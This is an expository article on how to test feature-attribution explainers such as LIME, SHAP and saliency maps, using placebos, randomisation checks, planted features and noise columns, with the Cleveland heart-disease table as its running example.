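# Testing explanation methods with added noise and planted features instead of human inspection

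## What a feature attribution claims and why it is hard to check

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction, such as that a patient has heart disease, by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. These methods, called explainers, are separate from the model. They compute the scores by feeding the model altered inputs and observing its outputs, or by examining its internals. The best-known explainers for tabular data are LIME and SHAP. Doctors, auditors and developers use the scores to decide whether to rely on a model, which makes sense only if the scores are correct.

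Take one patient from the Cleveland heart-disease table, a public set of 303 patient records with 13 features each. The patient, whom Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, use as an example, has a cholesterol level of 240 mg/dl, a maximum heart rate of 171 beats per minute under exercise, and an ST depression (a dip in the electrocardiogram during exertion) of 0.9 mm. Suppose a clinic computes risk with this invented formula, in which 1.0 and 150 stand for the average patient:

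risk = 0.45 + 0.10 × (ST depression − 1.0) − 0.004 × (maximum heart rate − 150)

The model predicts a risk of 0.356 for the patient. SHAP ranks maximum heart rate first, at −0.084, with ST depression far behind at −0.010. LIME, set to report the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, ranks ST depression first, at +0.12, and maximum heart rate second, at −0.092. The two explainers also give ST depression opposite signs, so we need a way to tell which one is right.

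The same puzzle arises with trained models. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, explained a random forest's prediction for "Patient 22" in a larger table that pools 1,189 records from five hospital systems. Their figures imply a predicted risk of about 34%, against an average of about 53%. SHAP ranked chest pain type first (−0.15), just ahead of the slope of the ST segment (+0.14). LIME ranked ST slope first (+0.19) and the absence of exercise-induced chest pain second (−0.13), and gave chest pain type almost no weight (−0.02). The forest had no separate test set, so it may predict poorly for new patients, but that cannot explain the disagreement because both methods were applied to the same forest.

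### The Cleveland table

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) is the standard source for the data. The full database has 76 attributes, but published experiments use only the 13 features and the diagnosis. The diagnosis comes from angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and patients are counted as having disease when a major vessel has lost more than half its diameter. The database records the diagnosis as a number from 0 to 4, which most experiments reduce to absence (0) or presence (1 to 4). Four of the features matter most for the tests that follow. The ranges below come from KEEL's *Heart Disease (Cleveland) data set*, and the clinical readings come from Padmanabhan and colleagues.

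| Column | Coding or range | Clinical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain type (cp) | 1 typical angina, 2 atypical angina, 3 non-anginal pain, 4 asymptomatic | Typical angina is the classic symptom, but the disease can occur without it |
| Maximum heart rate (thalach) | 71–202 beats per minute | A low maximum may indicate poor cardiovascular fitness |
| ST depression (oldpeak) | 0–6.2 mm, exercise relative to rest | A larger value reflects a shortage of blood to the heart muscle |
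| Cholesterol (chol) | 126–564 mg/dl | Higher levels generally increase plaque in the coronary arteries |

Chest pain type is easy to misread, because code 4 means no symptoms rather than the worst pain. The other nine columns are age, sex, resting blood pressure, fasting blood sugar, resting electrocardiogram, exercise-induced angina, ST slope, the number of major vessels visible under fluoroscopy, and the result of a heart scan (thal). Of the 303 rows, 297 are complete. Values are missing only from the vessel count and the scan result, according to the variable list in *Heart Disease* (Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues, 1989).

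### What four explainers compute

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it out, the procedure generates many altered versions *z* of the patient *x*, collects the model's prediction *f*(*z*) for each, weights each version by its closeness to the patient, and fits a small linear model *g* to the results:

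$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *D* is a distance, σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises explanations with too many features. The coefficients of *g* are the attribution. The clinic's formula is linear, so LIME recovers its slopes. Multiplying these by the standard deviations of 1.2 mm and 23 beats gives the +0.12 and −0.092 above, which would be the same for every patient.

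When a model is nonlinear, the choice of neighbourhood can change the attribution. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) proposes sampling around the nearest point where the predicted class flips, instead of around the instance being explained. For one patient in the 303-row heart dataset, LIME gave the vessel count a large negative influence on a support vector machine's prediction, while the boundary method gave it a large positive influence on the same prediction.

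SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the score of feature *i* as its average marginal contribution over all subsets *S* of the other features:

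$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in *S* are known. With 13 features there are 4,096 such subsets for each score, so software usually estimates the sum or exploits the model's structure. The scores add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the expression simplifies to the weight times the distance from the average, *w*(*x* − E[*x*]). The patient's heart rate is 21 beats above average, which gives −0.004 × 21 = −0.084, and the ST depression is 0.1 mm below average, which gives −0.010.

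So both rankings for the Cleveland patient were right. SHAP explained why this patient's risk differed from the average, and heart rate accounted for most of the difference. LIME measured how much the risk would change if a measurement changed by a typical amount.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network, and so does not suit a random forest. The user picks a baseline input *x′*, and the method adds up the model's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the patient:

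$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), so they depend on the baseline *x′*. If the clinic uses the average patient as the baseline, the scores equal SHAP's. If it uses a very fit person with no ST depression and a maximum heart rate of 190, ST depression scores +0.09 and heart rate scores +0.076, and the ranking reverses again.

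Two attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The first input is always the smaller along that line, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley calculation changes the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, in both orders. The output rises only after the second change, whichever input that is, so each input gets half the credit. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

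Permutation importance works on a whole dataset. It shuffles one column across patients, which keeps the column's distribution but destroys its link to the outcome, and measures how much worse the model predicts. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write this as a ratio they call model reliance:

$$MR=\frac{\text{expected loss with the column switched between patients}}{\text{expected loss with the column intact}}$$

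A value of 2 means that the model's error doubles, and a value of 1 means that it does not depend on the column. Unlike the other three explainers, permutation importance needs the true diagnoses. It measures how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy, and a feature can change predictions substantially without improving them.

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients give local attributions, which explain one prediction, while permutation importance gives a global attribution, which describes the model's behaviour over a population. Analysts often turn local scores into global ones by averaging their absolute values over patients, but the averages can hide disagreement between methods. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), LIME and SHAP correlated strongly on average importance but differed significantly on individual inputs. A test of global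 scores is therefore weak evidence about the explanation a doctor reads for a particular patient.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and two kinds of ground truth

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Evaluations often conflate the two. Suppose an explainer reported that the Cleveland patient's cholesterol of 240 had raised the clinic's risk score. Many doctors would find this plausible, but it would be false because the formula contains no cholesterol term. Conversely, a faithful explanation can look like a mistake, because a model trained on patients whom doctors had already sent for angiography may learn that having no chest pain raises the risk.

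The phrase "ground truth" has a similar ambiguity. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish data ground truth, the features responsible for the outcome in the process that generated the data, from model ground truth, the features that influence the model's prediction. Cholesterol contributes to coronary disease, so it belongs to the data ground truth, but it is absent from the model ground truth of the clinic's formula. An explainer that gives it zero is correct about the formula and wrong about the disease. The reverse can also happen. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case in which patient ID numbers correlated heavily with the diagnosis in the training data. If a model used the ID number to make predictions, the number would belong to its model ground truth even though it does not cause the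 disease. Faithfulness concerns only model ground truth, so a test that scores an explainer against data ground truth can penalise it for the model's faults.

SHAP can aim at either target, depending on a setting that many users never see. The term *v*(*S*) requires an expected output when some features are unknown. Lundberg and Lee define this as a conditional expectation, which fills in the unknown features with values typical of patients who share the known ones, and then approximate it by treating the features as independent. The clinic's formula does not use age, but older people tend to reach lower maximum heart rates, so learning that a patient is 75 changes the formula's expected output. Age therefore gets a nonzero score under the conditional version but exactly zero under the independent one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in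 general and that the application should decide. The independent version is the natural choice for testing faithfulness.

### Why real data has no answer key

The diagnosis column records who had narrowed arteries, so we can check a model's predictions against it, but no column records why a model gave someone 36%. We can read the reasons directly from the clinic's formula, but a random forest's reasons are spread over too many branching rules for anyone to read them that way.

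It is hard to check an attribution by deleting a feature and measuring how much the prediction changes. A model trained on 13 columns needs 13 values, so the deleted value has to be replaced with another. The replacement may create a patient unlike any in the training data, such as a fit 29-year-old with a maximum heart rate of 71, and the model's output for that patient reveals little about its predictions for real patients. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish between artifacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the explanation method.

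A model's accuracy doesn't determine which features it relies on. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models can fit a dataset almost equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. One model of the Cleveland data might rely on ST depression, and an equally accurate one on ST slope and exercise-induced angina. Each has its own model ground truth, which can change when the model is retrained.

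Agreement between explainers cannot replace a known correct answer. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, ran four explainers on one diabetes prediction from one neural network and got four different explanations. Body mass index pushed the prediction towards diabetes according to LIME and integrated gradients, but away from it according to SHAP. A majority vote would pick one direction but give no reason to believe it is correct.

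Explainers may agree because they share the same arithmetic. On the Cleveland heart-diagnosis dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found the same top ten features with several SHAP variants and with TreeInterpreter, a method that follows a prediction down the branches of a decision tree, while LIME ranked the features differently. SHAP and TreeInterpreter both divide up the gap between a prediction and an average, so their agreement is roughly what one would expect, and LIME's different ranking is not evidence against it. Agreement is even weaker evidence on a dataset this small, because any two top-ten lists drawn from 13 features must share at least seven.

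Belahcen and Mussard's result shows how hard it is to tell which attribution method is correct. They trained a model on the Cleveland table and compared the patient from the opening example with a second patient, who had the disease. They then divided the joint effect of cholesterol, heart rate and ST depression among the three features. An equal split gave cholesterol +0.0034, while their method, which follows the path between the two patients, gave it −0.0044. They describe the equal split as a sign error. It is an error by their own rule, but the heart data provide no independent way to check which sign is correct.

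A cardiologist's approval shows that an attribution is plausible, but not that it describes the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this limit applies to human judgement in general, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also object to answer keys that people write, since these record what the model *should* use, and an explainer has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones. A cardiologist can still usefully object when an attribution ranks a patient's ID number first, but cannot tell from the attribution alone whether the model relies on the ID number or the explainer has misreported a sensible model.

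Some researchers have turned to proofs instead, which are attractive because they can be checked without knowing the correct scores. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties they consider desirable, and Sundararajan and colleagues build integrated gradients from their own axioms. But although both methods rest on reasonable axioms, they give different scores for a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. A theorem about exact Shapley values also does not cover errors in a program that estimates them. One of the axioms still suggests a test: if a model's output does not depend on a feature, that feature's score should be zero. This test requires a feature whose role is known beforehand, and there are three ways to obtain one.

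- Add columns that carry no information about the outcome, and measure how much of the attribution falls on them.
- Plant a column that the model has to use in order to predict well, and see whether the explainer ranks it near the top.
- Explain a model whose workings are already known, such as a short formula, and compare the scores with the features it really uses.

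## What people can and cannot judge by looking at an explanation

All three tests take some work, whereas a cardiologist can read a list of 13 scores in a minute. If fasting blood sugar comes first, the list looks odd, but, as with the patient ID, the cardiologist cannot tell whether the model or the explainer is at fault. The list looks right if ST depression comes first, but the model may still have used something else, and the explainer may tend to give high scores to the columns doctors expect to matter.

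Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness is too strong, because a person can understand one model, such as the clinic's formula, and use it to test an explainer meant for others. Partial knowledge also helps. An engineer who deleted the patient ID column before training a model knows that the ID cannot affect its predictions, even without understanding the rest of the model. In both cases, the person compares the explanation with a fact about the model learned from another source. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument does hold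 when a viewer has no such fact and can only compare the explanation with expectations about medicine.

One could reply that meeting expectations is still weak evidence of faithfulness, because most models are sensible. Some invented figures show when this works. Suppose that 80% of models rely on sensible features, that 70% of explainers are faithful, and that an unfaithful explainer produces a sensible-looking list with probability *s*, whatever the model does. Then

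$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{sensible list})=\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\,s}$$

If *s* is 0.5, a sensible list raises the probability that the explainer is faithful from 70% to 79%. If *s* is 0.95, the same list lowers it from 70% to 66%, which makes the list slight evidence against the explainer. A sensible-looking explanation supports the explainer only if an unfaithful one would produce it less often than models are actually sensible. Looking at more explanations of the same model can't show whether this condition holds.

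Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the popular alternative of scoring explanations by how well people perform a task with them. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

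### Two experiments in which inspection worked

The best-known evidence in favour of inspection comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. They trained the first on raw newsgroup messages, which contain many accidental clues. For example, the word "Posting" has no connection to either subject, but it appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They trained the second on messages from which they had removed many such clues by hand. The first classifier scored higher than the second on held-out messages from the same newsgroups (94.0% versus 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects (57.3% versus 69.0%).

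Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared explanations of the two classifiers and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 workers, who saw at most six documents with six highlighted words each. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier, even though the other one had higher test accuracy. LIME's explanations worked best, but workers also did well with a cruder method that removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. To succeed at this task, an explanation only had to show a few words that plainly had nothing to do with religion, even if the scores it gave to words were inaccurate.

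In the second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of those predictions.

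After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12, almost half the group, to 25. These are large changes for a small group. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the photographs a second time.

In both experiments the researchers knew the flaw beforehand. They had planted the snow cue themselves and confirmed on 60 photographs that the classifier followed it, so they could tell that LIME was right to highlight snow. The students could not tell, and would have had the same reason to reject the classifier if it had recognised wolves by their faces and LIME had wrongly highlighted snow.

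### Placebos and misleading explanations

Explanations can be tested against a placebo, as drugs are. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk for a task modelled on LIME's text experiment. Participants saw explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. All the test listings were in New York, so the New York model was the right answer. Each person made ten choices.

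Everyone saw the same style of bar chart, but the bars showed either SHAP scores, the coefficients of one of two linear models (ridge or lasso regression), or random numbers as a placebo. Half of the conditions used 19 numeric features, and the other half added eight more, most of them categorical.

| Source of the bars | 19 features, % correct | 27 features, % correct | Overall, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
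| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

People who saw the random bars, which carried no information, still chose correctly 60% of the time with the larger set of features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants went against the instructions and picked whichever model showed the lower error on the listing. This strategy would have given five correct answers out of ten with the smaller set and six with the larger, almost exactly matching their scores. Without this placebo group, a score of 60% would have looked like evidence that the explanations worked.

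SHAP beat the placebo by nine percentage points with the larger set and by three with the smaller, so its explanations probably had some value for this task. The results for the linear models are more informative about inspection. Their bars came directly from the models' coefficients, so a separate explainer could not have introduced errors, but people still did no better overall than with random numbers. A benchmark based on these choices would have ranked the model's actual coefficients below a placebo. The task was also harder than LIME's, because most people can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but few know how much a review score should affect the rent in New York.

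People with relevant training can also misjudge an explanation, particularly when someone designs it to please them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the rest had some familiarity with it. The students ruled out race and gender above all, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using a short list of readable rules, one of which classed African American men who paid no rent as risky.

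They also built three simplified rule lists to explain the model, and each reproduced at least 97% of the model's predictions. Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

- Of those who saw the model's real rules, 9.1% trusted it.
- Of those who saw an explanation that included race, gender and the two preferred features, 10% trusted it.
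- An explanation with none of these four features raised trust to 70%.
- An explanation that left out race and gender but included the preferred features raised trust to 88%.

The groups were very small (9.1% would be one person in eleven), but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

The trick works because features overlap. Suppose that in a heart-disease table, every patient from hospital B has an ST depression above 1 mm and no other patient does. A model that predicts disease for everyone from hospital B and no one else will make the same predictions as a rule that predicts disease when ST depression exceeds 1 mm. If a clinic presented that rule as an explanation of the model, it would match every prediction but name the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for two perfectly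 correlated features, and show that close approximations exist whenever the permitted features can stand in for the forbidden ones. In their experiment, the students' approval depended on which features the explanations named. The explanations were deliberately deceptive summaries of a whole model, so the experiment doesn't measure how often LIME or SHAP misleads people by accident.

*Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, examined how data scientists use the SHAP software package and a tool for generalised additive models, which make predictions by adding up a separate curve for each feature. It combined close observation of 11 data scientists with a survey of 197. Jacovi and Goldberg cite it as evidence that even experts tend to trust the faithfulness of explanations too much, although nothing guarantees it.

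### Maps that look right when the model knows nothing

An explanation that depends on what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to image classifiers. An attribution for an image classifier gives every pixel a score and is usually shown as a heatmap, or saliency map.

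The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. The second trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled. The researchers trained this network to more than 95% accuracy on the training set, which it can reach by memorising the labels, but it can only guess on new images. Both tests compare the new maps with those of the properly trained network.

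Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the weight test. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces a prediction back through the network, and Guided GradCAM builds on it. Both produced the same maps however much of the network the researchers had randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in a picture without any model or training data. Such a method has a high value of *s* in the calculation above, because it traces the outline of the bird, where the viewer expects the model to look, and so the map seems convincing. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests.

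Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird was still recognisable in its maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the scores had become unrelated to the originals almost immediately. The outline remains because the formula multiplies each score by *x* − *x′*, the input minus the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned, and only brighter pixels can have nonzero scores. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up as a digit even when the network is random. The heart table has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the baseline is a person with no ST depression, every patient without ST depression gets a zero for it under any model, and a patient with 6 mm will tend to get a large score.

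Adebayo and colleagues had no panel of viewers, so they based their claim that an analyst could mistake the random maps for real ones on their own visual inspection and on numerical measures of similarity. By those measures, the rankings of the scores stayed similar when the researchers ignored the scores' signs, but lost all similarity when they included them. Most heatmaps show where the scores are much more clearly than whether they are positive or negative.

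*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the weight test in *Sanity Checks*, arguing that its results depend on the images. When a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so a method can produce similar maps for both without ignoring the model. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to identify, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed the modified test, as plain gradients did.

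This reply weakens the case against guided backpropagation but does little to support human inspection. A viewer still cannot tell from a sensible map of an ordinary picture with one object whether the network has learned anything. An explanation that stays the same after randomisation has failed to describe the model, at least on those data, but one that changes may still be wrong. For the Cleveland table, the label test is easier to use because a random forest has no layers of weights to randomise. One can shuffle the diagnosis column, retrain the forest and see whether the explainer's ranking changes.

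### Looking for a flaw that nobody has named

The students in the wolf experiment saw a mistake that pointed to snow, but in practice an auditor may have no such hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting flaws in image classifiers. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children in the "pre-puberty" class, so that a network could predict the class from the tag. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a network flawed if adding the planted signal to a clean image switched its prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

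The attribution methods found the tag when the image contained it. The flawed network's maps matched a map of the tag alone with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. But the normal network, which ignored the tag, also produced maps that highlighted it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On photographs of dogs, those scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.81. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, so an auditor could also accept a flawed network.

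When the image had no tag, the maps of the flawed and normal networks differed considerably, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42 across the tasks for three of the four methods. A computer could perhaps use such differences, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. But a person auditing a single network has no normal counterpart to compare it with, and would have to recognise the flaw from the map alone.

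Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups knew that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

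| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: flawed model | Warned: normal model | Warned: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for participants without a warning. This is slightly harsh, because those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, while those who saw no explanation gave it a 4, the same as the normal model. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful of the flawed model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who is undecided about a classifier has not detected that it relies on a spurious signal. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave the flawed model a median below 3, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspected concept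 beforehand.

### Electrocardiograms

Networks that read electrocardiograms often come with heatmaps that mark the important parts of the heartbeat. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* treats inspection of such maps as proof. It reports that maps made with a variant of GradCAM confirmed that a network analyses electrocardiograms much as trained cardiologists do. It also claims to have discovered from the maps that the falling side of the R wave, the tall spike in each beat, is crucial for telling male from female recordings. A map's plausibility is even weaker evidence for the second claim, because cardiologists have no settled expectation that would help them spot a wrong map.

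Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, ran a more demanding set of checks at the University Medical Center Utrecht. They had 873,710 electrocardiograms from 192,257 patients and nine diagnoses to predict. For each diagnosis they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and they applied 12 attribution methods to all 90 networks. They measured the maps these methods produced and did not test how people reacted to them.

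The networks predicted well, but their maps varied a great deal. Ten networks trained on the same data for the same diagnosis gave maps whose average correlation ranged from 0.29 for Guided GradCAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Arends and colleagues treat this variation as a weakness of the methods. But part of it may be due to the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models rely on different features, and faithful maps would then have to differ too. Either way, a cardiologist who sees a sensible map of one network learns little about the next network trained on the same records.

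The researchers ran the weight test on one network for atrial fibrillation. Most methods lost nearly all correlation with their original maps, but guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and plain gradients kept some of it even when the whole network was random. Plain gradients had passed the test on photographs in 2018, which fits the criticism that the outcome depends on the data.

Arends and colleagues also ran a removal test, in which they replaced the points that each method ranked highest with noisy estimates from neighbouring points, altering up to 30% of the recording in 30 steps. They measured the effect with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network gives a patient with the diagnosis a higher score than a patient without it. All the networks started above 0.95, and guessing would give 0.5. Altering the points chosen by SmoothGrad lowered the area to about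 0.50, and for most other methods it settled near 0.75. With GradCAM's choices it was still 0.92, so the network's performance hardly depended on the regions that GradCAM marked as most important. This shows why the look of such maps is not enough to support the earlier paper's claim about cardiologists, though it does not refute that claim, because the earlier paper used a different network and its own variant of GradCAM.

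SmoothGrad did best in the removal test, but in the weight test its explanations still resembled those for the original network. A clinic that ran only one test would form a different opinion of the method depending on which test it ran.

Clinicians seem lukewarm about saliency maps. Arends and colleagues cite a study by Riek and colleagues (2024) on electrocardiograms recorded before patients reached hospital, in which clinicians rated the maps' helpfulness at 0.66 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3. This rating measures how useful the maps seem, so a misleading map could have scored higher.

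Some newer work reports both kinds of evidence. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that its network's attributions agree with clinical expectations, with 61.4% of the importance on the QRS complex, the sharp deflection produced when the heart's main chambers contract, and only 4.7% on the flat baseline. This agreement alone would prove little, because the QRS complex is usually the largest deflection in the recording, and a method that multiplies gradients by the size of the signal will tend to favour it under any network. But the paper also includes two tests. Deleting the top 20% of features cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random ranking, and a weight test substantially degraded the maps. One weakness is that the importance figures average only over correctly classified recordings, whereas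 a doctor most needs an explanation to be right when the prediction is wrong.

### What inspection is good for

None of these tests can determine whether a model *ought* to use a feature. A faithful explainer will report a model's reliance on race, snow or a hospital tag in the same way as its reliance on ST depression, so someone has to recognise that the model should not use the first three. People are often good at this. When Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation accurately included race and gender, most students who saw it rightly did not trust the model; 10% did, almost the same as the 9.1% among those who read its real rules.

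Untrained people can also spot words a classifier should not use, if the subject is familiar. Ribeiro and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to mark such words for the raw newsgroup classifier, then retrained it without them. After three rounds, the classifier was noticeably better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The three rounds took each sequence of workers about 11 minutes in total. The workers also largely agreed with each other. Of about 200 words removed, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers.

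The viewer still has to come across the problem. An auditor will see a hospital tag highlighted in a heatmap only if they look at an image that carries the tag and, as Adebayo and colleagues advise, at the explanation for the class that the tag predicts. They may never notice a blurred background. Problems are easier to spot in tables because every feature has a name, and a cardiologist can go through all 13. Even so, a feature's name may not reveal that it is improper, for example if a clinic recorded it only after the diagnosis.

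The cardiologist's objection is most useful after someone has tested the explainer on columns whose role is known. In the invented calculation, an odd-looking list meant a flawed model only 59% of the time, because unfaithful explainers produced about half of the odd lists. Using an explainer known to be faithful removes that source of doubt. If blood sugar still ranks first, the cardiologist can raise it with whoever built the model.

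## Adding noise columns to a heart-disease table and scoring the explanation

The easiest way to get a feature with a known role is to add a column of random numbers to the heart-disease table. An analyst can then retrain the model and measure how much attribution the explainer gives that column, without knowing which of the 13 real features matter. If the explainer lists the random column as a main reason for a patient's risk, either the explainer is wrong or the model has learned to use the column.

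Several studies have explained models trained on the Cleveland table, but none seems to have reported this test on it. The procedure below therefore has no results, and its design choices come from tests on other data.

### Preparing the table and the model

The analyst first splits the 297 patients with complete rows into 208 for training (70%) and 89 for explanation, with the same proportion of patients with the disease in each set. The explanations should come from the 89 held-out patients because a random forest partly memorises its training data, including the random numbers in the noise columns, and because doctors need explanations for new patients. With so few rows, five-fold cross-validation is a good alternative. It trains five models, each on four fifths of the patients, and the analyst explains each model's predictions for the remaining fifth.

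The next step is to add the noise columns. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, drew theirs from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). In evaluating *GraphSVX* (2021), an explainer for neural networks that work on graphs, the researchers instead gave the new features the same distribution as existing ones. The simplest way to do this in a table is to add permuted (shuffled) copies of real columns.

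Gaussian columns take one line of code and work well enough when every real feature is continuous. Shuffled copies of the real columns suit the Cleveland table better because its columns differ so much. Sex has two values, so a decision tree can split the patients on it in only one way. A Gaussian column has a different value for each of the 208 training patients and offers 207 splits, one of which may separate the sick from the healthy fairly well by luck. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* warns that importance scores for random forests often overrate continuous features for reasons like this. A shuffled column of zeros and ones is a fairer comparison for sex, and a shuffled cholesterol column keeps the extreme reading of 564.

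The analyst needs to shuffle each copied column separately, because shuffling whole rows together would leave the copy of age correlated with the copy of maximum heart rate.

Another option is to overwrite real columns with noise instead of adding new ones. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) picked features at random, replaced their values with uniform random numbers from the same range, and retrained the model. This keeps the number of columns the same, but unlike adding columns, it removes a real feature each time, which in the heart table could be ST depression.

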